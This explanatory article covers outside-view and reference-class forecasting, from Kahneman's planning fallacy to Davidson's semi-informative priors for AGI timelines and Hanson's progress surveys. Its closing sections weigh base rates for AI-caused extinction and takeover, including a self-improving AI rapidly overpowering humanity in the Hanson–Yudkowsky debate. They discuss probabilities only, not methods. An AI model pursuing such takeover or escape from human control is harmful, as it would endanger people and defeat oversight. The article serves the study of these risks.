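# Outside-view reasoning and expert aggregation in forecasts of AI progress and harm

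## What the outside view is

The outside view is a way of forecasting an outcome from how similar past cases turned out. The inside view is the more usual approach, in which the forecaster works from the details and causes of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s while studying how people make predictions. The distinction later became common among people who forecast when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and how much harm it may do. Many of them now also use "outside view" to mean relying on expert surveys or the combined opinion of a crowd.

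### The textbook committee

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the idea to a committee he assembled to design a high-school course on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the members had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked each of them to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished textbook. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

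He then asked Seymour Fox, the committee's expert on curriculum development, how other teams at the same stage had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. The rest had all taken seven to ten years, as far as he could recall. He rated the committee slightly below average. The members talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

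The members' own estimates came from the inside view. They extrapolated from how long the first chapters had taken and how many remained. They made no allowance for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that later delayed the work, because nobody could have listed those in advance. Fox's answer about other teams was the outside view. Those teams formed the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Their 40% failure rate was a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in the reference class.

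Kahneman uses the base rate as a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a woman, knowing only that she lives in New York, should guess the average for women in the city. If they then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, they should guess higher. Similarly, Fox's remark that the committee was a little below average was a reason to move the estimate to an even later date.

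The eight years fell inside Fox's range, but Kahneman calls that a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. Fox was also working from memory. Evidence for the outside view has to come from studies with more cases.

### Evidence from plans and projects

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives an early account of why plans run late. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large, and people intuitively underestimate it. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting underestimates of how long projects take the planning fallacy. To correct for it, they proposed asking how long similar projects usually take.

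They also gave a procedure for combining the two views. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. They then judge how closely estimates of this kind tend to track outcomes, expressed as a correlation, and pull the estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

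Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books in its category sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that figure into a rough correlation by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. A publisher who cannot predict sales at all should estimate 4,000 for every book in the category, and one who predicts them perfectly should make no correction. How much to trust the inside view therefore depends on how accurate it has been in the past. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this procedure but said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

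Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, applied the argument to decisions in organisations. They wrote that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Decision makers anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, and the predictions are too optimistic.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Those who finished before the records closed had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half of the whole group finished even by the date they had given for everything going "as poorly as it possibly could". Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions were useful for ranking the students even though they were too optimistic on average.

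In a later experiment the researchers tried to correct the error. They gave 123 students a computer assignment of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and split them into three groups. Students in the control group predicted when they would finish, and were 1.3 days too optimistic on average. Those in the second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, and were still 1.0 day too optimistic. Those in the third group also had to work out what their past record implied for this assignment and describe how that outcome might come about. Their average error was 0.1 days.

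This is good evidence that past cases can remove a bias, but removing it did not make individual predictions more accurate, which matters when forecasting a single event. The third group's predictions missed by an average of 1.9 days in either direction, against 1.8 days in the control group, though the misses were now split between too early and too late instead of falling mostly on one side. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and Buehler and colleagues note that predictions based on that record would have been far too pessimistic. Other people who predicted the students' finishing times relied more on past experience and tended to choose dates that were too late.

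Large construction projects offer a longer record. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. He gives two reasons. Planners are sincerely too optimistic, and some of them deliberately understate costs to win approval. His remedy, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

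- find a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable;
- work out the distribution of their outcomes;
- place the new project in that distribution.

The UK's Department for Transport and Treasury decided in 2004 to use the method when appraising large transport projects.

Flyvbjerg's figures show how badly conventional forecasts did. None of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so the figures can't show how much better his own method would have done. For evidence of that, he relies on psychological experiments. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower, though still too high. Flyvbjerg also accepts that the method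 may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came to similar advice by studying "superforecasters", the people who did best in the forecasting tournaments he ran, mostly on geopolitical questions. They tend to break a question into parts, look for a base rate for each part, and adjust cautiously for the details. They also look for other perspectives, repeat the exercise and combine the results. They use the inside view both to break up the question and to make the adjustments.

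### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Most people are poorly calibrated. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky report that it typically does so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which they attribute to repetition and quick feedback.

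The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores of four imaginary forecasters on the same ten events, seven of which happen.

| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 | 0.21 |
| 95% for all ten | (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 | 0.27 |
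| 50% for all ten | (10 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 100% for five that all happen, 40% for five of which two happen | (5 × 0² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 | 0.12 |

The forecaster who says 70% every time is calibrated but only repeats the base rate. The one who says 95% is overconfident and scores worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. The last forecaster is also calibrated but scores much better, because they can partly tell which events will happen. A good inside view can improve on a base rate in this way.

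### What AI forecasting lacks

All of these tests drew on many similar cases that had already finished. The students had earlier assignments, Flyvbjerg had decades of completed railways and roads, and Tetlock could score the answers to his questions once the outcomes were known. A forecaster of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, has no earlier cases of machines reaching that point. They also can't make the forecast a hundred times and learn from the errors, as a meteorologist can.

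Kahneman and Tversky noted this difficulty in 1977. Their examples of questions with little or no relevant record included the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and they thought long-term forecasts always lacked directly relevant data. They suggested substituting a broader question that does have a record. For example, a forecaster could estimate England's future share of the world market in one kind of transport system by starting from its present share across many technologies and adjusting for the trend. Forecasters of AI do much the same when they use the history of other inventions. The resulting number depends on a judgement that the substitute cases are similar enough, and people disagree about which cases are, especially when forecasting how much harm AI may do.

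Popular advice on the planning fallacy often includes this condition too. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, recommends asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, provided the new project is "broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects".

### How the term widened

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, asked people to stop using the term altogether. His essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, opens with someone's remark that because nobody has ever seen an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid rise in AI capability), any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there is plenty of past experience. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by the term:

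- reference class forecasting, the original meaning;
- extending a trend, such as the growth of the world economy;
- averaging the results of several methods, with weights chosen by intuition;
- correcting for a suspected bias, for example by moving a date later because one's friends are all excited about AI;
- deferring to many people, through expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom;
- distrusting conclusions that sound strange or like science fiction;
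- appealing to a prior, meaning a starting probability, which may come from nothing more than intuition.

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included deferring to a few trusted people, although deferring to many people was on the "outside view" list. One well-known model of when AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

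Kokotajlo thought each of the practices suited some situations, but he objected that the good reputation of reference class forecasting was being "illicitly transferred" to the others. Someone who adds ten years to a forecast because enthusiasts are biased has chosen the ten years by intuition, and has probably not looked for biases in the other direction. The planning studies do not support this kind of adjustment. He wanted people to name the practice they were using, so that others could ask what justified it.

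Many readers agreed with him, but several objected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, shared the complaint but doubted that the proposed remedy would work. He expected people to relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting" and pick a class that gave the answer they wanted. He proposed a test: if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the argument is only an analogy. He wrote that in the successful experiments, people predicted from cases of really the same kind, such as using how late they were with Christmas presents in other years to predict how late they would be this year. Another reader replied that this was a difference of degree, because even treating next year as similar to the last ten is a judgement, though a far easier one than any about AI.

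One reader gave the fullest defence of the term. He had rarely found it confusing, because speakers usually made clear which trend or survey they meant. He thought most items on the list were alike in using statistics or a comparison class rather than a causal model of the thing in question. In his view, deferring to experts fits this description because it relies on how often experts turn out to be right. He therefore thought Tetlock's results were some evidence about the whole list, but weaker evidence the further a practice was from what Tetlock tested. He preferred the smaller fix of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since every question has several.

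As an example, he also cited the argument that AI had recently reached insect-level intelligence on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. Human-level AI, the argument went, would therefore follow once computers matched the human brain. He pointed out that respected writers had made similar comparisons with insects decades earlier, which was a reason to distrust the new one. Another reader questioned the reference class, suggesting that at least one of the earlier writers had used "insect-level" as a throwaway phrase for "not very clever".

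A later reviewer objected that a permanent ban goes well beyond tabooing a word, which the reviewer understood to mean avoiding it for a while to recall what it was for. The reviewer had also seen the slogan "taboo the outside view" make conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that other people had found it helpful, and stood by his version.

His point about evidence is stronger than his case for banning the term. Even the reader who defended the term agreed that support weakens as a practice moves away from what the studies tested, and a survey of AI researchers is very different from a database of finished railways. Relying on such a survey needs separate evidence, such as how well researchers have predicted their field in the past. People can still use the phrase if they say which practice they mean.

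### Past cases and other people's opinions

The EA Forum's glossary entry *Inside vs. outside view* gives two of these meanings. In one, the forecaster looks at similar past situations. In the other, the forecaster takes into account that other people have thought about the question and reached different answers. Most published quantitative forecasts about AI that don't argue from the technology use one of these two approaches.

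Estimates from past cases depend on which cases the forecaster counts and how, and anyone can inspect the list and propose a different one. Estimates from opinion depend on who answers, how the question is worded and how the answers are combined. Readers usually can't see whether a respondent consulted a base rate, built a detailed model or guessed. Using the result also involves some deference, which means moving one's own estimate towards someone else's because of who they are, and people dispute how much deference AI experts have earned.

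The textbook committee produced an estimate of each kind within a few minutes. The slips of paper were a small opinion survey, and Kahneman collected the answers privately before anyone could sway the others. The answers agreed closely, but the project took about four times as long as they predicted. Fox, the only expert on curriculum projects in the room, had written down a similar number. He already knew how the other teams had fared, but he had not connected that with his own forecast until Kahneman asked.

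## Estimating when advanced AI arrives from the record of other inventions

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) developed a way to derive a base rate for AGI from other inventions. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a research field. Every year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

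He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. He picked 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with a 2016 guess by the head of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years above 10%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The answer is then (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

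For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) that the next year succeeds. Davidson counts 64 failed years up to 2020, which makes the chance for the following year 1/66. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail as well is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is about 80%, leaving a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

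Davidson thinks this is much too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Replacing one-year trials with two-year trials lowers the chance of success in the first decade to 83%, and using monthly trials raises it to 99%.

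### Replacing the one-half

Davidson's solution is to choose the probability that the first trial succeeds, here called f, instead of accepting Laplace's 1/2. Laplace's rule assumes one success in two imaginary trials. Davidson assumes one success in 1/f imaginary trials, so f = 1/300 means one success and 299 failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n)

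The chance that it fails is therefore (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f + n). Multiplying these chances over m years produces the same cancelling as before and leaves (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + n + m). Subtracting that from one gives the formula:

chance of AGI within m years = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

If no system meets Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. Laplace's f = 1/2 gives a probability of 10 / (1 + 70 + 10), or about 12%. Using f = 1/300 gives 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. The table applies the formula from both starting years.

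| f | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 (n = 64, m = 16) | AGI by 2036, seen from 2026 (n = 70, m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The choice of f, the starting estimate of the yearly chance of success, matters far more than the decades of failure. For someone who started at 1/1000, 70 years of failure lower the next year's chance only to 1/1070, because they already expected a very long project. For someone who started at 1/2, it falls to 1/72. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for ages and failed" is a weak argument for a very low probability. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that the project would take hundreds or thousands of years from the start. The failures are stronger evidence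 against confidence that AGI is very close.

Two other choices make less difference. Assuming half an imaginary success instead of a whole one makes each failure count for more and, with f = 1/300, lowers Davidson's 2020 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%. Counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC lowers it only to about 3%, provided that ancient centuries, when progress was slower, count for less than modern ones.

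### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f.

| Reference class | What he took from it | Implied f | His view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, and he expected few of them to arrive within a decade | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly informative |
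| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve an open one with a chance of about 1 in 170 per year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

From these he settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He chose the classes because he could get numbers from them, and doesn't claim they are the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including the long gap between the first ideas for flying machines and the Wright brothers, and ancient ambitions such as immortality.

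Davidson has the least trust in the class with the best data, mathematical conjectures. AGI differs from any conjecture far more than conjectures differ from one another, so by Yudkowsky's test the comparison is only an analogy. The class Davidson trusts most has a selection problem, because all 11 examples are successes. Under the formula, a median of 75 years corresponds to an f of about 1/76. Davidson's cautious estimate is roughly a quarter of that, to allow for failures missing from the list, but the size of the allowance is a guess.

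### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

The calculation so far counts a year in the 1960s, when AI had few researchers and slow machines, as much as a year in the 2010s. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He set f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same estimate as before. The number of AI papers had grown about 11% a year, so AI went through more trials per year than a typical field. More trials mean more past failures but also more future chances to succeed, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

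In a further version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power that goes into the largest AI system. Davidson needed an exchange rate between computing power and research, and based it on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Total research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated about five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. He also had to guess the cost of the largest training run in 2036, and used figures from $100 million to $100 billion. The central estimate was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to versions in which serious attempts at AGI began only recently. He admits that the exchange rate uses the kind of technical evidence that the exercise was meant to exclude.

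To combine the three versions, Davidson gave each a starting weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the versions that had assigned the highest probability to the lack of AGI so far. For example, suppose two methods start with equal weight, and one gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2020 while the other gave 1%. The first gave a 20% chance of no AGI by then and the second gave 99%, so the weights move to about 17% and 83%.

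Davidson's central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%. He set the starting weights by intuition. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%. That lower figure is the one that now applies, though people may still come across the 8%.

### Objections to the calculation

The formula makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, which can't be right. Davidson accepts this objection and tried models in which researchers have to solve several separate problems, either in any order or one after another. These models give AGI a much lower chance of arriving in the early years. But after 35 to 50 years, their yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple formula's, provided all the models give the same chance of success in the first century.

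They agree because Davidson assumes nothing about how many problems are left. Suppose three independent problems have each remained unsolved since 1956. Even Laplace's rule, which tends to give high estimates, gives each only a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance that all three are solved is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Judging that three such problems remain, rather than one, makes the estimate 25 times smaller.

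Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method. One reader commented that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, so it can't have a sensible probability, and called the approach "useless". Davidson's partial answer is to ask how likely success should be within 50 or 100 years and work backwards to f, rather than think about 1956 on its own. An f of 1/300, for example, means a 25% chance within a century. That question is easier to answer, but the reader is right that nothing in the history of AI measures f.

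Another worry is that the method would give a decent chance of success to anything people have sought for long enough. Davidson replies that for turning lead into gold he would use a much earlier start date, count very few people working on it, and put more weight on its being impossible. This is reasonable, but it means that the method relies on the forecaster's judgement to avoid absurd answers.

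Three academics reviewed the report. One objected that reducing many possible methods to a single probability hides how unsure the forecaster is. An 8% based on intuitive weights looks the same as an 8% based on a large set of past cases. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text, making readers search for them.

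The most serious gap is that Davidson didn't test the method on past inventions, so his percentages have no track record. He suggested doing this by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the method would have given calibrated forecasts for them.

### Hanson's survey of past progress

Hanson had earlier used a simpler method that relies on AI's own rate of progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking a few researchers with 20 years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time. They said about 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

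Robin Hanson kept asking AI researchers he met how far their subfields had come toward human-level intelligence. They generally said less than 10% of the way, according to *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. Only one researcher, in the slowest-moving subfield, had seen progress speed up.

Hanson calls this an outside-view calculation because it extends a past rate instead of predicting future breakthroughs. But each answer depends on a researcher's judgement of how much of an unsolved problem remains, which is an inside view. Davidson deliberately left out such judgements.

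Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson's results conflicted with other surveys, in which researchers asked directly for a date had typically put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away. One possible explanation she gave was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

A larger survey in 2016 supports that explanation. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied Hanson's arithmetic to both sets of answers, assuming that progress would continue at its average past rate and that human-level AI would arrive once the median subfield got there. The answers from Hanson's respondents implied a wait of 372 years, and those from the 2016 survey implied 36. Among 2016 respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield, as Hanson's had, the figure was 142 years.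 Experience therefore accounts for part of the gap, but the method is not much use for setting a date if it can give either 36 or 372 years depending on who is asked.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of a steady pace. If a subfield covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, it would need 380 more years at that pace, but only about 66 if it covered twice as much in each following 20-year period as in the one before.

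### What later progress does to each estimate

Later progress seems to count against Hanson's estimate. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogical reasoning, told him that her field had covered about 5% of the distance in 20 years, a rate that implies 400 years in total. Her best-known program, Copycat, worked on letter puzzles, such as finding the change to "ijk" that matches the change from "abc" to "abd". A critic of Hanson's forecast later argued that AI had more or less solved puzzles of this kind. They are only a small part of how people use analogies, but progress on them seems faster than that rate would suggest.

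Hanson's method also assumes that each subfield has its own distance to cover and advances at its own speed. Language models have since advanced many subfields at once. AI Impacts records Hanson's view that AI progress is unlikely to come in large lumps, one of the points he long disputed with Yudkowsky.

Davidson's estimate has a different problem: it can hardly respond to progress. When each trial is a year, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year falls with every year that passes without it, and nothing short of AGI could raise it. The versions based on researchers and computing power respond to growth in those inputs, but not to what the resulting systems can do. In 2021 Davidson listed writing a novel and conducting scientific research among the tasks on which AI was not close to matching people. If AI learned to do both but still fell short of AGI, the year would count as another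 failed trial in his formula.

Forecasts that do use evidence about the technology have instead moved towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports this shift over the past five years in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The markets and the computing models now centre on the 2030s. According to the review, the field has few settled forecasts to check these methods against, so the shift doesn't prove the new dates right. Language models did most of the review's drafting under human direction, which is a reason to read it with some care.

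### Using the result as a starting point

A falling prior and earlier forecasts don't contradict each other, because the prior leaves out most of the evidence. Davidson suggests forming a prior from his method and then asking whether the state of the technology, expert surveys and economic trends suggest a higher or lower probability. The stronger that other evidence is, the less the prior matters. For example, his method isn't needed to predict when the next iPhone will come out if Apple has already announced the release date.

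The update is easiest to do with odds. A 4.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose someone thinks that AI systems like today's are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 21, or about 32%. The same evidence would raise the 2.6% estimate, which uses f = 1/300, to about 21%, and Laplace's 12% to about 58%.

The factor of ten is made up for the example, and no record exists for measuring the real one. People who disagree about AGI by 2036 may therefore be disagreeing about the starting point, the strength of the evidence or both, so it helps to state the two numbers separately. Someone who starts from the version based on computing power has already allowed for its rapid growth, and raising the estimate again for that reason would count the growth twice.

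## Choosing past cases to estimate how much harm AI may do

Davidson used reference classes to estimate a starting chance for the arrival of AGI, and the top of his range was ten times the bottom. The choice of class matters far more for estimates of harm. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past cases that might indicate how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction in its first 50 years. The table shows four of his classes, and the average for the last is more than 1,000 times the average for the first.

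| Reference class | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species affected by the arrival of a much more intelligent one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

Freitas-Groff chose the weights partly by intuition. His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across all his classes, and average 0.03% to 4% depending on how he combines them. He calls the work rough and expects readers to adjust the result.

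He also estimated that such an AI would end up controlling 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans, a much higher estimate. Some of the cases behind it are governments and companies, which control a great deal without wiping out the individuals around them. Forecasters of "harm" therefore have to specify whether they mean extinction or loss of control.

### Failed predictions and earlier inventions

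Using earlier predictions of doom as the past cases gives a very low estimate of harm from AI. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called taw put the belief in a coming AI upheaval in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which by taw's count had come true 0% of the time. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) similarly place current fears among "technopanics", meaning intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology. In *AI risk again*, Hanson (2023) points out that impressive demonstrations have set off fears of total automation about every three decades since at least the 1930s, and that those fears were wrong each time.

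This record is a good reason not to treat widespread alarm as strong evidence of danger. It can't show that extinction is impossible, because no one could have compiled it unless every past prediction of human extinction had failed. For the same reason, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about extinction risk, and most of that history came before the technologies people now worry about. The 0% also depends on which beliefs count, since someone who predicted that industry would transform the world would have been right.

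Earlier inventions give a higher number, though none of them caused extinction either. To get an estimate above zero, Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, where Laplace added one of each. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1)

His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 threatening inventions, since 0.5/82 is 0.61%. His highest, 6.3%, corresponds to about seven cases, the number left if similar inventions are grouped into categories. The tenfold difference comes from how he counts the same history.

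The same counts rule out only high risks of extinction. If each of 81 inventions had carried a 5.5% risk, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all, so a risk that high looks unlikely. With only seven cases, the risk per case would have to be about 48% for the chance of survival to be that low.

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found no technology that had caused a catastrophe killing 1% of the world's population within a decade. He takes this as a reason to lower the estimate for AI, but he doubts that AI is a typical technology. It can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in groups, as could several past causes of catastrophe. A list of past inventions also can't include future breakthroughs, which ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) says in *Extinction of the human species* may produce more devastating weapons or accidental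 disasters.

### Species and societies that met a more capable one

According to Steinhardt, the fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years, or a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century for a single species. But between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammal species died out, compared with about 4% expected from the background rate. Relying on a review of the evidence, Steinhardt attributes these extinctions mainly to humans, with climate change contributing.

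Even that wave of extinctions was slow. Losing 34% of species over 40,000 years works out at a risk of roughly 0.1% per species per century. A forecaster who applies that rate to humanity's next century gets a far lower risk of extinction than one who applies the full 34%. An advanced AI might act far faster than Stone Age hunters, so years are a doubtful unit, but we can't get a better one from the fossil record.

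People who compare AI with the arrival of humans are usually thinking of the eventual outcome, in which less intelligent animals met humans and nearly all the large mammals went extinct. Freitas-Groff includes this comparison because most arguments about superhuman AI rest on intelligence itself, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. The main objections he gives are that animals may go extinct for biological reasons that have no counterpart in AI, and that AGI may differ in kind from any intelligent species. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, might be a closer match because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for similar resources, but their base rate is unclear.

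Steinhardt's account of why extinctions are rare also weakens the simple version of the comparison. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they spread into regions where animals had no defences against them, ate many kinds of food, hunted in coordinated groups and used tools. Losses were smallest in Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside people. Greater ability alone was not enough to cause extinctions, so the comparison holds only to the extent that AI resembles humans in these other respects.

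Steinhardt thinks the resemblance is close enough to worry about. He uses wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 to estimate a 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then adds 10 percentage points for AI. Two thirds of his 15% total therefore comes from his judgement about AI.

Meetings between human societies suggest a milder outcome. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, observes that Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders. The implication for AI depends on whether people would be inside the growing economy, as the rest of Western Europe was, or outside it. One reader of Hanson's essay doubted the comparison because a company can keep an AI's code secret, whereas farming and industrial methods were easy to copy.

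### Hanson and Yudkowsky on unprecedented events

Hanson complained that almost everyone writing about a future leap in machine intelligence imagined the details of how it would happen. He preferred to look at earlier leaps in growth, and counted four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky later listed the doubling times Hanson had used: 34 million years for brain size, 230,000 years for the number of human hunters, 860 years for the number of farmers, and about 15 years for the modern economy.

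On these figures, each kind of growth was roughly 60 to 270 times faster than the one before. A similar jump would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to between 3 and 14 weeks. Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. He also argued that the first adopters had gained a smaller advantage with each new kind of growth, because people had become better at sharing innovations and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next jump, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

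Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design would get better at making improvements, and might pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. In the exchange that followed Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008), Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

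Yudkowsky thought the outside view would fail for self-improving AI because the causes of progress would change, whereas the causes of late homework stay much the same. His example was Moore's law, the long-running, rapid growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that growth. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he expected progress to speed up regardless of the last hundred years of data, though he did not claim to know by how much. For events of this kind, he thought the best anyone could do was reason about causes and draw loose conclusions without numbers.

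Hanson replied that comparing different things means ignoring some details, and that the skill lies in knowing which ones matter. When judging whether a hammer is safe to hold up in a lightning storm, its conductivity matters and its colour doesn't. Economists had spent decades testing which features matter for growth, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own concepts, and few others had used them. Because new concepts are easy to invent, Hanson wanted people to try them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future.

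Yudkowsky then asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a serious limit on his rule, because although it guards against theories that merely sound good, a forecaster following it might have failed to foresee the arrival of humans, one of Hanson's own four leaps.

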